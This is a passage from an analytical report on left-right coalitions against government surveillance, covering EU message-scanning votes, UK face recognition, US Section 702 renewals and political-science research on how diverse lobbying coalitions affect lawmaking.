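| Socialists and Democrats (center-left) | 80 | 39 |
| Renew Europe (liberal) | 28 | 46 |
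| European People's Party (center-right) | 172 | 1 |
| European Conservatives and Reformists (right) | 17 | 52 |
| Patriots for Europe (far right) | 34 | 35 |
| Europe of Sovereign Nations (far right) | 0 | 25 |
| Members without a group | 0 | 28 |
| Total | 331 | 304 |

The 304 opponents closely resembled the American coalition, with 117 from the three groups on the left and 112 from the three groups to the right of the EPP. The vote was about procedure, so some opponents may have objected only to the rush.

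Two days later, MEPs voted 314 to 276 to reject the extension, but the motion failed because this was the bill's second reading, when the Parliament can reject the governments' text only with a majority of all its members, about 360 votes. More than 100 MEPs did not take part, which had the same effect as voting to keep the extension. In a separate vote, 322 MEPs supported restricting scanning to suspects identified by a judicial authority, which was also too few.

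Most of those voting opposed the measure in the first vote, a point emphasized in *EU Parliament greenlights Chat Control 1.0* (2026) by Patrick Breyer, a former Pirate Party MEP and one of the measure's best-known critics. The Parliament then exempted encrypted messages, and a motion to reject the amended text failed by 276 to 286, according to the European Parliament's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of the ePrivacy Directive*. (The newspaper Tageblatt's *Keine Mehrheit für die Chatkontrolle* (2026) presented these figures as a majority against the law itself.) The exemption apparently satisfied some opponents, although Breyer called it symbolic because companies don't scan encrypted messages anyway. The governments adopted the rules on July 23, and companies may scan unencrypted messages until April 3, 2028.

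### The talks on a permanent law

As of early December 2026, the Parliament and the governments still disagreed about the permanent law. The Parliament wanted searches limited to known material and particular users, with a judge's approval. The anoni.net community's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) reports that at least nine governments wanted companies to be free to search everyone's unencrypted messages for known images, new images and grooming.

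The negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave out encrypted messages. But Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, reported on a leaked proposal from Ireland, which was chairing the Council, to remove the explicit protection for these messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warned that companies might then scan messages on users' devices. Breyer (2026), in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*, reported that nearly 600 scientists had also urged the EU to give up indiscriminate scanning.

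Germany had become a less reliable ally. Campaigners wrote to its justice minister on December 1 to remind her of the government's 2025 promise. They said the interior ministry now supported voluntary scanning of people under no suspicion. The next round of talks was planned for December 8.

### Britain: a call to stop, then more cameras

In October 2023, 65 members of the House of Commons and House of Lords called for an immediate stop to live face recognition by police and private companies. They included David Davis, a Conservative former minister, and Caroline Lucas of the Green Party. The statement was not binding, and the government faced no expiring law that would have forced it to respond.

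Police in England and Wales scanned nearly 4.7 million faces with live cameras in 2024, more than twice as many as in 2023. In the year to September 2025, London's Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces and made 962 arrests, about one for every 3,100 faces. The force counted only ten false alerts, although eight of them involved Black people. The police can therefore reasonably argue that the system works. The main objection is that they also scan millions of people they have no reason to look for.

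A court had more effect than the parliamentarians, but it did not stop the technology either. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled for Ed Bridges, a campaigner whom South Wales Police had scanned in Cardiff. The judges found that police had too much freedom to decide whom to put on a watchlist and where to place cameras, and that the force had not done enough to check the software for bias by race or sex. Police forces could fix these problems by writing better policies, and they kept using the technology. Shaun Thompson, a community worker whom the London system wrongly flagged in 2024, later challenged the Metropolitan Police's policy in the High Court.

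Britain still has no statute written specifically for police face recognition. The Labour government opened a consultation on one in December 2025, and the next month it announced plans to increase its camera vans from 10 to 50. In November 2026, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) promised new safeguards and an independent watchdog. EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) names the Police Reform Bill as the planned law. The government's biometrics commissioner supported legislation but wanted Parliament to spell out the safeguards. Such a law could limit police, but it would also give them a firmer legal basis for using the cameras, which is very different from what the 65 parliamentarians had asked for.

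### Who can afford to wait?

A coalition that wins a vote in the European Parliament sets the position of Parliament's negotiators, but how much of that position reaches the final law depends largely on what would happen if the talks failed. Without an AI Act, police could have kept using live face recognition under existing data-protection law. Most MEPs also wanted the rest of the act, which covered chatbots and hiring software among other things, passed before the European elections of June 2024. The governments could therefore hold out for exceptions. American negotiators had a similar advantage when they dropped the warrant rule from large spending bills.

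Mandatory scanning of messages was easier to stop than voluntary scanning because companies would have no duty to scan if the talks failed. When the temporary exemption lapsed in April 2026, the Parliament gained an advantage on voluntary scanning too, because it would stay illegal until there was a deal. The July extension reversed this by allowing scanning until April 2028 even if the talks fail, so delay now favors the governments over the MEPs who want scanning to require a judge's approval.

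Secrecy also helps the governments. Campaigners can see how each MEP votes, but they learned about the Council's recent positions mostly from leaks. Rudl published a classified German cable showing that Ireland was considering bringing in the leaders of the Parliament's groups because the Parliament's negotiators would not give way. Ireland denied contacting the group leaders.

The governments could try to extend the temporary rules again in 2028. Opponents would need about 360 votes to block an extension at a second reading, regardless of how many MEPs were absent, and they had 314 in July 2026.

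## What holds these coalitions together, and what splits them?

Left and right can work together on surveillance because they need to agree on only one rule, and government abuses have given each side its own reason to want it. The alliance is usually weakest in the president's party. Since 2013, each party in the House has supported limits more strongly under the other party's president, so the coalition has tended to lose votes on one side as it gained them on the other.

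### Who stayed and who left

No single membership list covers the whole period. The table compares four lists that campaigners or lawmakers made for different purposes, so a group's absence from one does not prove that it changed its position.

| List | From the right | From the left, and civil-liberties groups |
|---|---|---|
| 2005, members of Patriots to Restore Checks and Balances | American Conservative Union, Americans for Tax Reform, Free Congress Foundation, two gun-rights groups and two others | ACLU |
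| 2014, supporters of the USA FREEDOM Act | FreedomWorks, National Rifle Association, Competitive Enterprise Institute, R Street Institute and others | ACLU, Brennan Center, Center for Democracy and Technology, EFF, Council on American-Islamic Relations and dozens more |
| 2018, groups that Zoe Lofgren named in the House | FreedomWorks, Gun Owners of America | NAACP, Color of Change |
| 2026, endorsers of the Government Surveillance Reform Act | Americans for Prosperity, Consumer Choice Center | ACLU, Brennan Center, Center for Democracy and Technology, Demand Progress, Fight for the Future, Muslim Advocates and others |

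An ACLU press release lists the 2005 members, and New America lists the 2014 supporters. The 2014 list is the closest complete one to the 2015 campaign. Roll Call's *Civil Liberties and Odd-Duck Congressional Coalitions* includes Lofgren's four examples, and *Lofgren, Davidson, Wyden, and Lee Introduce Bipartisan FISA Reform Bill* (Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren, 2026) lists the 2026 endorsers.

The civil-liberties groups have mostly stayed. The ACLU is on all three of the longer lists, and the Brennan Center and the Center for Democracy and Technology are on both the 2014 and 2026 lists. The conservative membership has changed almost completely. None of the seven conservative groups that joined in 2005 is on the 2014 list, and none of the 11 names that New America listed under "right side groups" in 2014 is among the 14 endorsers of the 2026 bill. No gun-rights organization endorsed that bill,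 though gun-rights groups are on every earlier list.

FreedomWorks, which closed in May 2024, was the most important loss. It had rallied conservative callers in 2015, and its political action committee planned, according to The Christian Science Monitor, to call out Republicans who were failing on civil liberties. Its farewell statement, RealClearWire's *FreedomWorks Closes Its Doors* (2024), said its model had become outdated and it could no longer reach beyond the Republican Party's conservative base. Weigel (2024), in *FreedomWorks collapse marks the end of the Tea Party era*, reported that its fundraising had dropped and its newer activists were much more populist than the old ones. Its president, Adam Brandon, told Semafor that the party's libertarian wing "just didn't fit anymore."

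The House came within one vote of adopting a warrant rule less than a month before FreedomWorks closed, with more Republican support than ever. That support probably came less from libertarian organizing than from anger at the FBI, which populists shared. The anger was enough to win Republican votes while a Democrat was president. After Trump returned to office, a Republican who voted for renewal had little to fear from the president's supporters, and FreedomWorks no longer existed to criticize the vote.

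Some people stayed in the campaign after their organizations or jobs changed. Bob Barr chaired the 2005 alliance and is on the 2014 list as an individual. Bob Goodlatte endorsed the USA FREEDOM Act in 2014 as the Republican chair of the House Judiciary Committee, and in 2026 he spoke for the Project for Privacy and Surveillance Accountability, an advocacy group he advises. Jason Pye, a former FreedomWorks lobbyist, endorsed the 2026 bill for the Due Process Institute, which works with both parties. These people know the issue and the other side's lobbyists, but they cannot replace an organization that could generate enough calls to fill a senator's voicemail.

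### How opponents work together

The alliance has always limited what its members have to agree on. The 2005 alliance made only three demands, and its members did not have to defend each other's positions on taxes or abortion. Weyrich expected it to add demands only if all the members agreed.

Members have disagreed more about how visible to be. The 2005 alliance wanted publicity. Its members told Fox News that a group from across the political spectrum would stop politicians from calling critics of the Patriot Act un-American, as they had during the original debate. That defense works only if the public knows who belongs to the group. By 2015 the Snowden leak had already drawn attention to the issue, and some groups worried more about what their own supporters would think of their partners. These groups lobbied for the same result as their partners without publicizing the connection.

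This kind of campaign needs someone whom all sides will talk to. In 2015 one of the coordinators was Sascha Meinrath, founder of the technology think tank X-Lab. The Monitor reports that the network pledged millions of dollars to candidates of both parties and asked its members' tens of millions of supporters to contact Congress. Different groups approached different lawmakers, so a conservative senator who heard from FreedomWorks never had to meet the progressives.

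In the announcement of the 2026 bill, each group gave its own reason for backing it, and none mentioned another's. Muslim Advocates warned about mass surveillance that "chills dissent," and Asian Americans Advancing Justice objected that officials scrutinize Asian Americans disproportionately in the name of national security. Goodlatte spoke of balancing security with constitutional rights. Pye complained that Congress had expanded surveillance in its last renewal.

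The 2026 bill was much broader than the demands of 2005. It combined a warrant rule for Section 702 with a ban on data purchases, new limits on intelligence collection outside FISA and several other changes. Every group can find something to endorse in a bill that long, but every agency also has a reason to oppose it. The proposals that have come closest to passing the House have been shorter. Even some endorsers saw the 2026 bill partly as a source of text. Alex Marthews of the Fourth Amendment group Restore the Fourth urged the judiciary committees to combine its best parts with those of two rival bills.

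### A grievance for each side

Weyrich's case against the Patriot Act's definition of terrorism shows how the coalition used to recruit. He warned that the government could use the definition against opponents of abortion, antiwar demonstrators, and protesters on either side of the gun debate. These were mostly predictions, whereas later campaigns had documented cases.

The most important case for the right was the surveillance of Carter Page. The FBI obtained four successive FISA orders against Page, starting in October 2016, and the inspector general later found 17 significant errors and omissions in its applications. The equivalent for the left was a surveillance-court opinion, released in May 2023, that described searches of Section 702 data for 133 people arrested during the protests after George Floyd's murder.

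The same opinion described a search for information about more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. It did not name the candidate, so donors to either party could imagine they were included. Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, said at a March 2023 hearing that he believed he was the member of Congress whose name the FBI had wrongly searched several times.

These cases do not all support the same remedy. A judge had approved the surveillance of Page under a different part of FISA, so a warrant rule for Section 702 would not have protected him. He needed someone in the courtroom to challenge the FBI's claims, which is closer to what the Lee–Leahy amendment of 2020 proposed. A warrant rule fits the searches for protesters and donors much better, because no judge had reviewed them.

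Being searched did not necessarily make a lawmaker join the coalition, either, as LaHood led the House Intelligence Committee's working group on renewing Section 702. Abuses give each side a reason to act, but party leaders can try to satisfy the angriest people with something weaker than a warrant requirement. For example, Republicans who mainly want to punish the officials responsible may settle for criminal penalties.

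### Does support depend on who is president?

If lawmakers distrust surveillance mainly when the other party controls it, support for limits should rise in the party that loses the White House. House votes allow a rough test of this. The percentages in the table exclude members who did not vote.

| Vote | President | Republicans for limits | Democrats for limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Votes to add limits** | | | |
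| July 2013, end bulk collection of phone records | Obama (D) | 94 of 228 (41%) | 111 of 194 (57%) |
| January 2018, Section 702 reform with a warrant rule | Trump (R) | 58 of 236 (25%) | 125 of 180 (69%) |
| April 2024, Section 702 warrant rule | Biden (D) | 128 of 214 (60%) | 84 of 210 (40%) |
| **Votes against renewing Section 702 without a full warrant rule** | | | |
| January 2018, six years | Trump (R) | 45 of 236 (19%) | 119 of 184 (65%) |
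| April 2024, two years | Biden (D) | 88 of 214 (41%) | 59 of 206 (29%) |
| April 2026, three years | Trump (R) | 22 of 215 (10%) | 169 of 211 (80%) |
| June 2026, three weeks | Trump (R) | 19 of 210 (9%) | 199 of 206 (97%) |

The House did not vote on a warrant rule in 2026, so the table also compares votes on renewal. The April 2026 figures are based on the party split in Bloomberg Government's *House Backs Controversial Spy Powers Law After Several Tries* (2026), and the June figures on Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026).

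Both parties shifted as the theory predicts every time the presidency changed hands. Between 2018 and 2024, Republican support for adding limits rose by 35 percentage points, while Democratic support fell by 29. Republican opposition to renewal then fell from 41 percent to 10 percent, while Democratic opposition rose from 29 percent to 80 percent. The June vote is weaker evidence because Democrats were also protesting Bill Pulte's appointment.

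The changes nearly canceled each other out. The three proposals to add limits each received between 44 and 50 percent of the vote, even though the parties' contributions varied. If both parties had voted in April 2024 as they did when they were out of power, with 60 percent of Republicans and 69 percent of Democrats in favor, the warrant rule would have passed with about 274 of 424 votes. That can't happen in practice, but it shows how much support the coalition loses because one party always holds the presidency.

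Which party holds the presidency does not fully explain these votes. In 2013 Democrats were more willing than Republicans to restrict a program run by a Democratic administration. The votes are also hard to compare because the proposals differed, many members left between votes, and Republicans learned about the errors in the applications to surveil Carter Page only after 2018. Following the same members from one vote to the next would be a better test of the presidency's effect.

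Changing sides can also be reasonable. When the House considered the three-year renewal in April 2026, Jamie Raskin objected that the bill's safeguards depended on "Kash Patel, to be the check and balance against Kash Patel" (quoted by NOTUS). A power that relies on officials to police themselves is more dangerous under officials people don't trust. But a warrant rule would bind every later administration, and most House Democrats had voted against one in 2024, when their party held the presidency.

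Some advocates have been more consistent than the parties. After the press revealed in December 2005 that President George W. Bush had let the NSA bypass the surveillance court, the conservative founders of the Patriots alliance called for open hearings on their own party's president, according to Reason's *Fourth Amendment Republicans*. The House Republicans who opposed renewal in 2026 also went against their own party. They were few, but Speaker Mike Johnson could lose only two Republican votes if every Democrat was present and opposed him, according to the Washington Examiner's *The weekslong FISA battle that ended in an overnight defeat*. In January 2018, by contrast, 45 Republican opponents could not stop a renewal because 65 Democrats voted for it.

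### When both ends vote against the middle

Political scientists usually measure lawmakers' ideology from their votes. The standard methods place lawmakers on a line from left to right and assume that the chance of a yes vote on any bill only rises, or only falls, along that line. These methods therefore rate a Democrat who often votes with conservative Republicans as fairly conservative.

*Ends Against the Middle* (Duck-Mayr and Montgomery, 2023) shows how ideology scores based on votes can misplace legislators who oppose the same bill for opposite reasons. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez often voted against her party in 2019 and 2020 because she thought its bills did not go far enough, while Republicans opposed the same bills for going too far. A widely used index therefore ranked her as one of the most conservative Democrats in the House. Among Republicans, the standard method and the paper's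 method differed most on Thomas Massie and Chip Roy, who often reject their party's bills as not conservative enough.

Their method, which adapts a model from psychology, gives each bill a "bliss point," the position on the line where support is strongest. Support falls with distance in either direction. The model first imagines four responses: no from the left, yes from the left, yes from the right and no from the right. It then adds the two kinds of yes together and the two kinds of no, because a roll call records only the vote. For a simple yes-or-no vote, the formula reduces to

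P(yes) = 1 / [1 + e^(−αw) × (e^(αd) + e^(−αd) − 1)]

Here *d* is the distance between the legislator and the bliss point, *w* is roughly how far support extends on either side, and *α* is how sharply support drops.

In a hypothetical example, five legislators vote on a bill that renews Section 702 with more paperwork but no warrant rule. The bliss point is 0, *w* is 1.5 and *α* is 3.

| Legislator | Position | Vote | Chance of yes, standard model | Chance of yes, bliss-point model |
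|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive Democrat | −2 | No | 60% | 18% |
| Mainstream Democrat | −1 | Yes | 60% | 82% |
| Centrist | 0 | Yes | 60% | 99% |
| Mainstream Republican | +1 | Yes | 60% | 82% |
| Libertarian Republican | +2 | No | 60% | 18% |

A standard curve, which can only rise or fall, fits these votes best when it is flat. Because three of the five voted yes, it gives everyone a 60 percent chance of doing so, regardless of ideology. The chance of exactly this set of votes is about 3 percent under the standard model and 45 percent under the other model.

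Duck-Mayr and Montgomery estimate that nearly 17 percent of the roll calls in that House had a pattern like this. Across both chambers from 2007 to 2020, the share ranged from about one in ten to one in three. So the surveillance coalition's voting pattern is fairly common in Congress, though it is unusual for such a coalition to be able to agree on a bill, as this one has.

In one of their examples, from early 2019, Republicans opposed a government funding bill because it had no money for a border wall, while some left-wing Democrats opposed it because it did not cut enough from border detention. No rewrite could have satisfied both. In the imaginary vote on Section 702, by contrast, both opponents want a warrant rule, and adding one could win them over. The model cannot distinguish these situations because the votes look the same.

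A left-right line may also be the wrong way to describe views on surveillance. The columnist Walter Shapiro, writing in Roll Call about the 2018 debate, saw a division between the national-security establishment and congressional outsiders. He placed Nancy Pelosi, Paul Ryan and Adam Schiff in the establishment, and Jerrold Nadler, a liberal from Manhattan, and Ted Poe, a conservative from Texas, among the outsiders. That suggests a second line, running from trust in the security agencies to distrust. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery found that a second line does not usually distort their model's results, but they acknowledge that it could if the trait it measured were strongest at both ends of the first, as distrust of the agencies may be.

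Surveillance votes can also split mostly by party instead of setting the ends against the middle. In June 2026 nearly all Democrats, including many moderates, opposed renewal, and a small group of Republicans from the far end of their party joined them. Washington Examiner's *House votes down FISA patch, risking first-ever lapse in key spy power* (2026) names the Democrats who supported renewal, among them Josh Gottheimer, Henry Cuellar and Jared Golden, all from the party's moderate wing.

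### What pulls the alliance apart

The public has often been less worried about surveillance than the coalition. In January 2015, the Pew Research Center found that 49 percent of Americans thought antiterrorism policy did not go far enough, while 37 percent thought it restricted civil liberties too much. Shapiro, who cites the poll in *Why Congress Awoke From Its National Security Slumber* (Brennan Center, 2015), argues that Congress acted anyway because most members feared a primary challenge more than a general election, and so listened to libertarians and civil-liberties liberals. An attack can reverse that calculation within days, as the 2016 vote after the Orlando shooting suggests, because members who support limits partly to please activists then have to worry about other voters.

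Party leaders and the intelligence committees are a more constant obstacle, because they work together across party lines too. In 2013 the Obama administration and John Boehner, the Republican speaker, fought the amendment on phone records. Leaders also decide what reaches the floor. Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, said in June 2026 that a warrant rule "would pass today if Republican leadership put it up for a vote" (quoted in Townhall, 2026). Her claim could not be tested without that vote. If 80 percent of Democrats had supported the rule, it would have needed about 45 Republicans, roughly twice as many as opposed the April renewal.

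Presidents have more influence over their own party. During the 2018 debate, Trump connected FISA with spying on his campaign, then within two hours urged Congress to renew Section 702. In April 2024, when he was out of office, he wrote "KILL FISA," and 19 House Republicans blocked debate on that year's renewal. They relented after Speaker Mike Johnson cut the term from five years to two. Representative Matt Gaetz, a Florida Republican, told NBC News that they had "just bought President Trump an at bat," meaning that Trump could shape the next renewal if he won. Trump won, and in April 2026 he asked for an 18-month renewal with no changes.

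Some Republicans refused even then. Massie wrote that 19 of them had withheld their votes in June to protect constitutional rights, and that leaders should add a warrant rule if they wanted Republicans to pass the bill (quoted in DeCamp (2026), *House Rejects Bill To Renew Warrantless Spy Powers*).

Partial reforms divide the coalition because its members disagree about how much reform is enough. Johnson's failed five-year renewal of April 2026 included harsher penalties for abuse and some language about warrants. According to the Washington Examiner's *House passes short term extension of FISA spy authority*, 12 Republicans opposed it, compared with 20 who opposed the unchanged extension the same night. The concessions appear to have satisfied several holdouts, but too few for it to pass. The USA FREEDOM Act had divided the coalition in a similar way in 2015.

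But a change of approach can also attract supporters. After the 2013 amendment failed, reformers stopped trying to defund the phone-records program and proposed rewriting the law instead. Six members who had voted against the amendment and two who had missed the vote became original sponsors of the new bill. A spokesman for its author, Jim Sensenbrenner, pointed out that the amendment would have passed 213 to 211 if all eight had supported it.

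Riders, which are unrelated measures attached to a bill, can split an alliance that agrees on the bill itself. The ACLU (2005) complained that Republican negotiators had attached several "poison pill" measures to the Patriot Act renewal. The package that House Republicans blocked in April 2024 came with resolutions denouncing Biden's immigration policies and opposing one-sided pressure on Israel over Gaza, which would have made it harder for a progressive who wanted surveillance reform to support the package. The digital-currency ban of April 2026 also appealed to conservatives, but it left the House bill "dead on arrival in the Senate" (WYSU, 2026).

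The partners also disagree about private companies. In the announcement of the 2026 bill, Hajar Hammado of Demand Progress complained about brokers who sell personal information "to anyone willing to pay," while Representative Warren Davidson complained that the government buys data it would otherwise need a warrant or subpoena to get. The bill mainly addresses Davidson's complaint, since it stops federal agencies from buying the data without a warrant but lets brokers keep selling it to other customers. Progressives can accept this as a start, but many libertarians would not want the law to go further.

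### The left's objection to its allies

Some progressives think the alliance itself is a mistake. In October 2013, before a rally in Washington against NSA surveillance, Tom Watson wrote in Salon that libertarians and "hard-right ideologues" were taking over the cause. He said they stood "in direct opposition to almost everything I believe in as a social democrat."

W. James Antle III answered him in *Is NSA Reform Too Bipartisan?*, published in The American Conservative, writing that libertarians could hardly hijack a privacy movement they had helped to build, and that working together on surveillance had not changed anyone's mind about health care. He argued that supporters of surveillance were less selective about their allies, and that if the left refused to work with the right, the practical alternative was the policy of Bush and Obama.

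The 2013 vote supports Antle. Even if every Democrat who took part had voted for the amendment, it would have needed 18 Republican votes to pass. Antle also warned against "situational constitutionalism," the habit of defending legal limits only when the other party holds power. The swings in the House since then suggest he was right to worry, and Republicans were at least as prone to this habit as Democrats.

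Watson's objection is more persuasive about the agenda than about the votes. Groups that want to limit both government and corporate power can get conservative help mainly with limiting government, and they may postpone limits on corporations to keep their partners. That compromise makes more sense when progressives cannot win alone. Maryland's Democrats did not have to make it when they restricted data sales to immigration agencies in 2026. Progressives can seldom avoid it in the U.S. Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to advance.

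## Does a diverse coalition make a law more likely?

Research on lobbying is only somewhat encouraging for the coalition against surveillance. In Congress, committees are somewhat more likely to take up bills that many different interests support, and legislators who attract cosponsors from the other party get more of their bills through. Neither finding shows that an alliance of left and right makes a law more likely to pass. A study of lobbying at federal agencies tested bipartisan coalitions separately and found that they had no extra influence.

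### Getting a committee's attention

Most bills in Congress die because the committee that receives them never takes them up. In *Prioritized Interests*, Lorenz (2017) studied whether lobbying affects which bills committees take up, using the public positions that interest groups took on 4,757 bills introduced between 2005 and 2014. MapLight, a nonprofit, had collected these positions from news stories, websites and letters to Congress.

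Lorenz measured diversity with a list of 430 industries and causes. Three drug companies that support a bill count as one interest, but a doctors' association, a health insurer and a patients' group count as three. A bill's score is the number of interests in favor minus the number against. Lorenz counted a bill as "considered" if a committee held a session to amend it or sent it to the full chamber.

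Committees were 9.3 percentage points more likely to consider bills with a diversity score one standard deviation above average than bills one standard deviation below it, a gap of about 18 interests. (Lorenz writes "9.3%," but the model's coefficients imply percentage points.) With diversity held constant, an equivalent two-standard-deviation increase in the number of organizations, about 43, went with a 10.8-point drop in the likelihood of consideration. Campaign contributions from the interests involved had no clear effect.

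The coefficients also show roughly how much new supporters change a bill's chances. Suppose a bill has a 20 percent chance of committee consideration and already has more supporters than opponents. Adding ten groups from ten interests not yet represented would raise the chance to between 23 and 24 percent, leaving aside any change in campaign contributions, while adding ten from interests already represented would lower it to about 18 percent. By this estimate, civil-liberties groups backing a warrant bill should prefer a gun-rights group to another organization like themselves. But an association of hotels or cloud companies would help just as much, because the variable counts industries and causes and does not directly measure ideology.

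Lorenz found that diverse coalitions helped bills sponsored by members of the majority party, mostly when different parties controlled Congress and the White House. Bills from the minority party showed no clear benefit overall. This put Ron Wyden and Zoe Lofgren, both Democrats, at a disadvantage in 2025 and 2026, when Republicans controlled Congress and the White House. Their position should improve in January 2027, when Democrats, who won both chambers in the November 2026 elections, take control of Congress under a Republican president.

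A bill that gets committee consideration is also still far from becoming law. It has to get time on the floor, pass both chambers and avoid a veto. The Email Privacy Act passed the House unanimously but never passed the Senate. Party leaders, who control the floor, may also block a bill even when a coalition has won over the committee.

### Why would unlikely allies be persuasive?

Lorenz explains the pattern by noting that committee chairs have limited time, so they must consider both how much they value a bill and how likely it is to pass. Suppose a chair values one bill at 10 and gives it a 10 percent chance, and values another at 6 with a 30 percent chance. The expected values are 1 and 1.8, so the second bill gets the committee's time. Diverse support raises the chair's estimate of a bill's chances, because more members of Congress will hear from a group that matters in their districts.

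In LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress*, Lorenz gives two examples from the 2017–2018 Congress. The opponents of the Republican bill to replace Obamacare represented many more interests than its supporters did, and the bill failed. The Republican tax cut passed with the more diverse coalition behind it, even though more organizations opposed it than supported it. Both cases fit the theory, but Republicans also agreed with each other much more about taxes than about health insurance.

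Diverse coalitions may be more believable because they are hard to keep together. Lorenz takes this point from the political scientist Robin Phinney, who studied the alliances around welfare reform in the 1990s. If the ACLU and the National Rifle Association (NRA) endorse the same clause, a senator can be fairly sure that neither did so out of loyalty to the other.

*Can Transpartisan Coalitions Overcome Polarization?* (Hurlburt and Polimedio, 2016) describes a different mechanism. A conservative legislator may want to know whether a proposal is truly conservative before asking whether it can pass. Praise from a Fox News host reassures them that it is, much as a labor union's endorsement would reassure a liberal. This reassurance would matter most to ordinary members who fear a primary challenge, while a sign that a bill can pass would matter most to the chairs and leaders who decide what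 comes to a vote. The surveillance coalition needs both, but an endorsement from the right may provide only the reassurance.

An experiment with congressional staff in Washington supports part of the credibility argument. In *Lobbying Influence and Agenda Setting in Congress*, LaPira (2013) had staff set priorities in a simulation of lobbying on health policy. The experiment varied whether the coalition behind an issue was credible and whether its argument appealed to values or to evidence. Staff gave priority to issues backed by credible coalitions. Evidence-based arguments helped only with staff who used a "noncompensatory" strategy, rejecting any option that failed on one point, whatever its other merits.

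Because LaPira controlled what the staff saw, the result is better evidence of cause and effect than a comparison of real bills. But the experiment tested whether a coalition was credible, not whether its members came from opposite ends of politics. It also measured priorities on health policy. A staff member who trusts a coalition on hospital payments might still defer to the FBI on surveillance.

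### The ACLU with Sony, or the ACLU with the NRA

The least encouraging evidence for the surveillance coalition comes from research on federal rulemaking. Anyone can comment on a rule that a federal agency proposes, and groups often sign comments together. *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (Dwidar, 2021) examines joint comments on nearly 350 rules proposed between 2005 and 2015. Agencies favored recommendations from coalitions of different kinds of organizations, but they did not favor those from bipartisan coalitions.

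In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy* (2019), Dwidar used the ACLU to illustrate the difference between organizationally diverse and bipartisan coalitions. If the ACLU works with Sony, the coalition is organizationally diverse because it joins an advocacy group with a business, whereas if it works with the NRA, the coalition is bipartisan. The second pairing has occurred in the surveillance debate, where both groups supported the USA FREEDOM Act in 2014.

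Dwidar measured influence by using plagiarism-detection software to find phrases that a comment shared with the final rule. Some of those phrases could have come from the agency's original proposal, so Dwidar removed quotations of the proposals from about 225 comments and measured them again. The new scores closely matched the old ones. Shared wording is still an imperfect measure, because a coalition might get a paragraph of technical language adopted but lose on the sentence it cared about most.

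Dwidar thinks organizationally diverse coalitions give agencies better information, without the divisions that come with partisanship. Agency officials also have less use for a bipartisan signal than legislators, who need to assemble a majority. The study's test of bipartisanship may also have been weak. Dwidar told the Niskanen Center that most coalitions were largely nonpartisan, or combined nonpartisan groups with groups from one party. If few contained both Democratic-leaning and Republican-leaning groups, the study could easily have missed a benefit from bipartisanship.

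Dwidar also found that larger and richer coalitions had more influence. *Coalitional Lobbying and Intersectional Representation in American Rulemaking*, a related study of groups that represent marginalized people, found that organizational diversity and money brought coalitions influence, but that working in a coalition did not by itself. Lorenz found no such advantage from size or campaign money in congressional committees, so what works with an agency may not work in Congress.

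European evidence suggests that diversity can even make a coalition less successful. Junk (2019), in *When Diversity Works*, studied 122 lobbying coalitions on 50 issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. More diverse coalitions were more likely than coalitions of similar groups to get what they wanted on issues that attracted a lot of lobbying, but less likely to on issues that attracted little.

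Junk argues that policymakers worry more about a backlash when many groups are watching, so they value a sign of broad support more. Competition from other groups also gives the coalition's members a reason to settle their differences. Without that competition, they still have to negotiate with partners they dislike but gain less from doing so. Section 702 attracts heavy lobbying whenever it comes up for renewal, which should favor a diverse coalition. A state bill on an obscure kind of data purchase might do better with a few groups that already agree. But Junk mainly had in mind alliances of businesses and advocacy groups, so the result may not apply to alliances of left and right.

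### Cosponsors from the other party

Studies of legislators come closer to measuring cooperation between left and right. *The Bipartisan Path to Effective Lawmaking* (Harbridge-Yong, Volden and Wiseman, 2022) examined every public bill introduced in Congress from 1973 to 2016 and calculated the average share of cosponsors on each member's own bills who came from the other party. In one two-year Congress, for example, Robert Aderholt, an Alabama Republican, had two bills with cosponsors. Democrats were two of the five cosponsors on one and two of the three on the other, so his score was the average of 40 and 67 percent, or about 53 percent.

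Researchers compared the share of each member's cosponsors who came from the other party with a score for how far the member's bills got, from introduction to enactment. The average score is 1. When the share rose by one standard deviation, about 19 percentage points, the score rose by 0.08 in the House and 0.06 in the Senate. The researchers equate this gain of 6 to 8 percent with two or three more terms in office. The gain was greatest when about half of a member's cosponsors came from each party, and it did not shrink as the parties grew further apart.

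Attracting cosponsors from the other party helps, but much less than holding formal power. By the study's estimates, a House member whose share of cosponsors from the other party rose from zero to half would gain about 0.45 points, while becoming a committee chair would add about 2.8. Cosponsoring the other party's bills did not directly make members more effective, but members who did so attracted more support for their own bills in return.

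Dobson (2025), in *The Bipartisan Path Revisited*, found a similar pattern in 401,720 bills from 43 state legislatures between 2009 and 2018. The benefit again peaked when slightly under half of the cosponsors came from the other party. The data leave out Montana, where few legislators cosponsor bills, and Maine, which does not record cosponsors consistently. Those states passed two of the surveillance laws with the broadest support from both parties.

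These studies measure success in a way that poorly suits the surveillance coalition. Harbridge-Yong pointed out in Vanderbilt University's *Quantifying the power of bipartisan coalitions* (2023) that inaction by Congress benefits some conservatives who want smaller government. The effectiveness score doesn't count obstruction. A libertarian who helped block an 18-month extension of Section 702 in April 2026 would have earned no points for it, although blocking renewals is one of the things the coalition does best.

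### Four campaigns from both ends

Hurlburt and Polimedio drew lessons from four New America case studies of whole campaigns by groups from opposite ends of politics. The campaigns covered criminal justice, Pentagon spending, climate change and the Common Core school standards. Only the criminal justice campaign had produced broad policy change. They concluded that the coalitions "had more power to disrupt than to construct alternative policies."

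The Pentagon campaign began in 2011, just after Tea Party Republicans who cared more about cutting spending than about defense entered Congress. Progressives and libertarians helped rally votes to keep defense spending under the limits set that year, and spending fell for four years. But the cuts were automatic, so the campaign only had to stop Congress from undoing them, much as opponents of a surveillance power with an expiration date only have to stop its renewal. After the rise of the Islamic State and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2014, defense hawks in both parties restored much of the money through a separate war fund.

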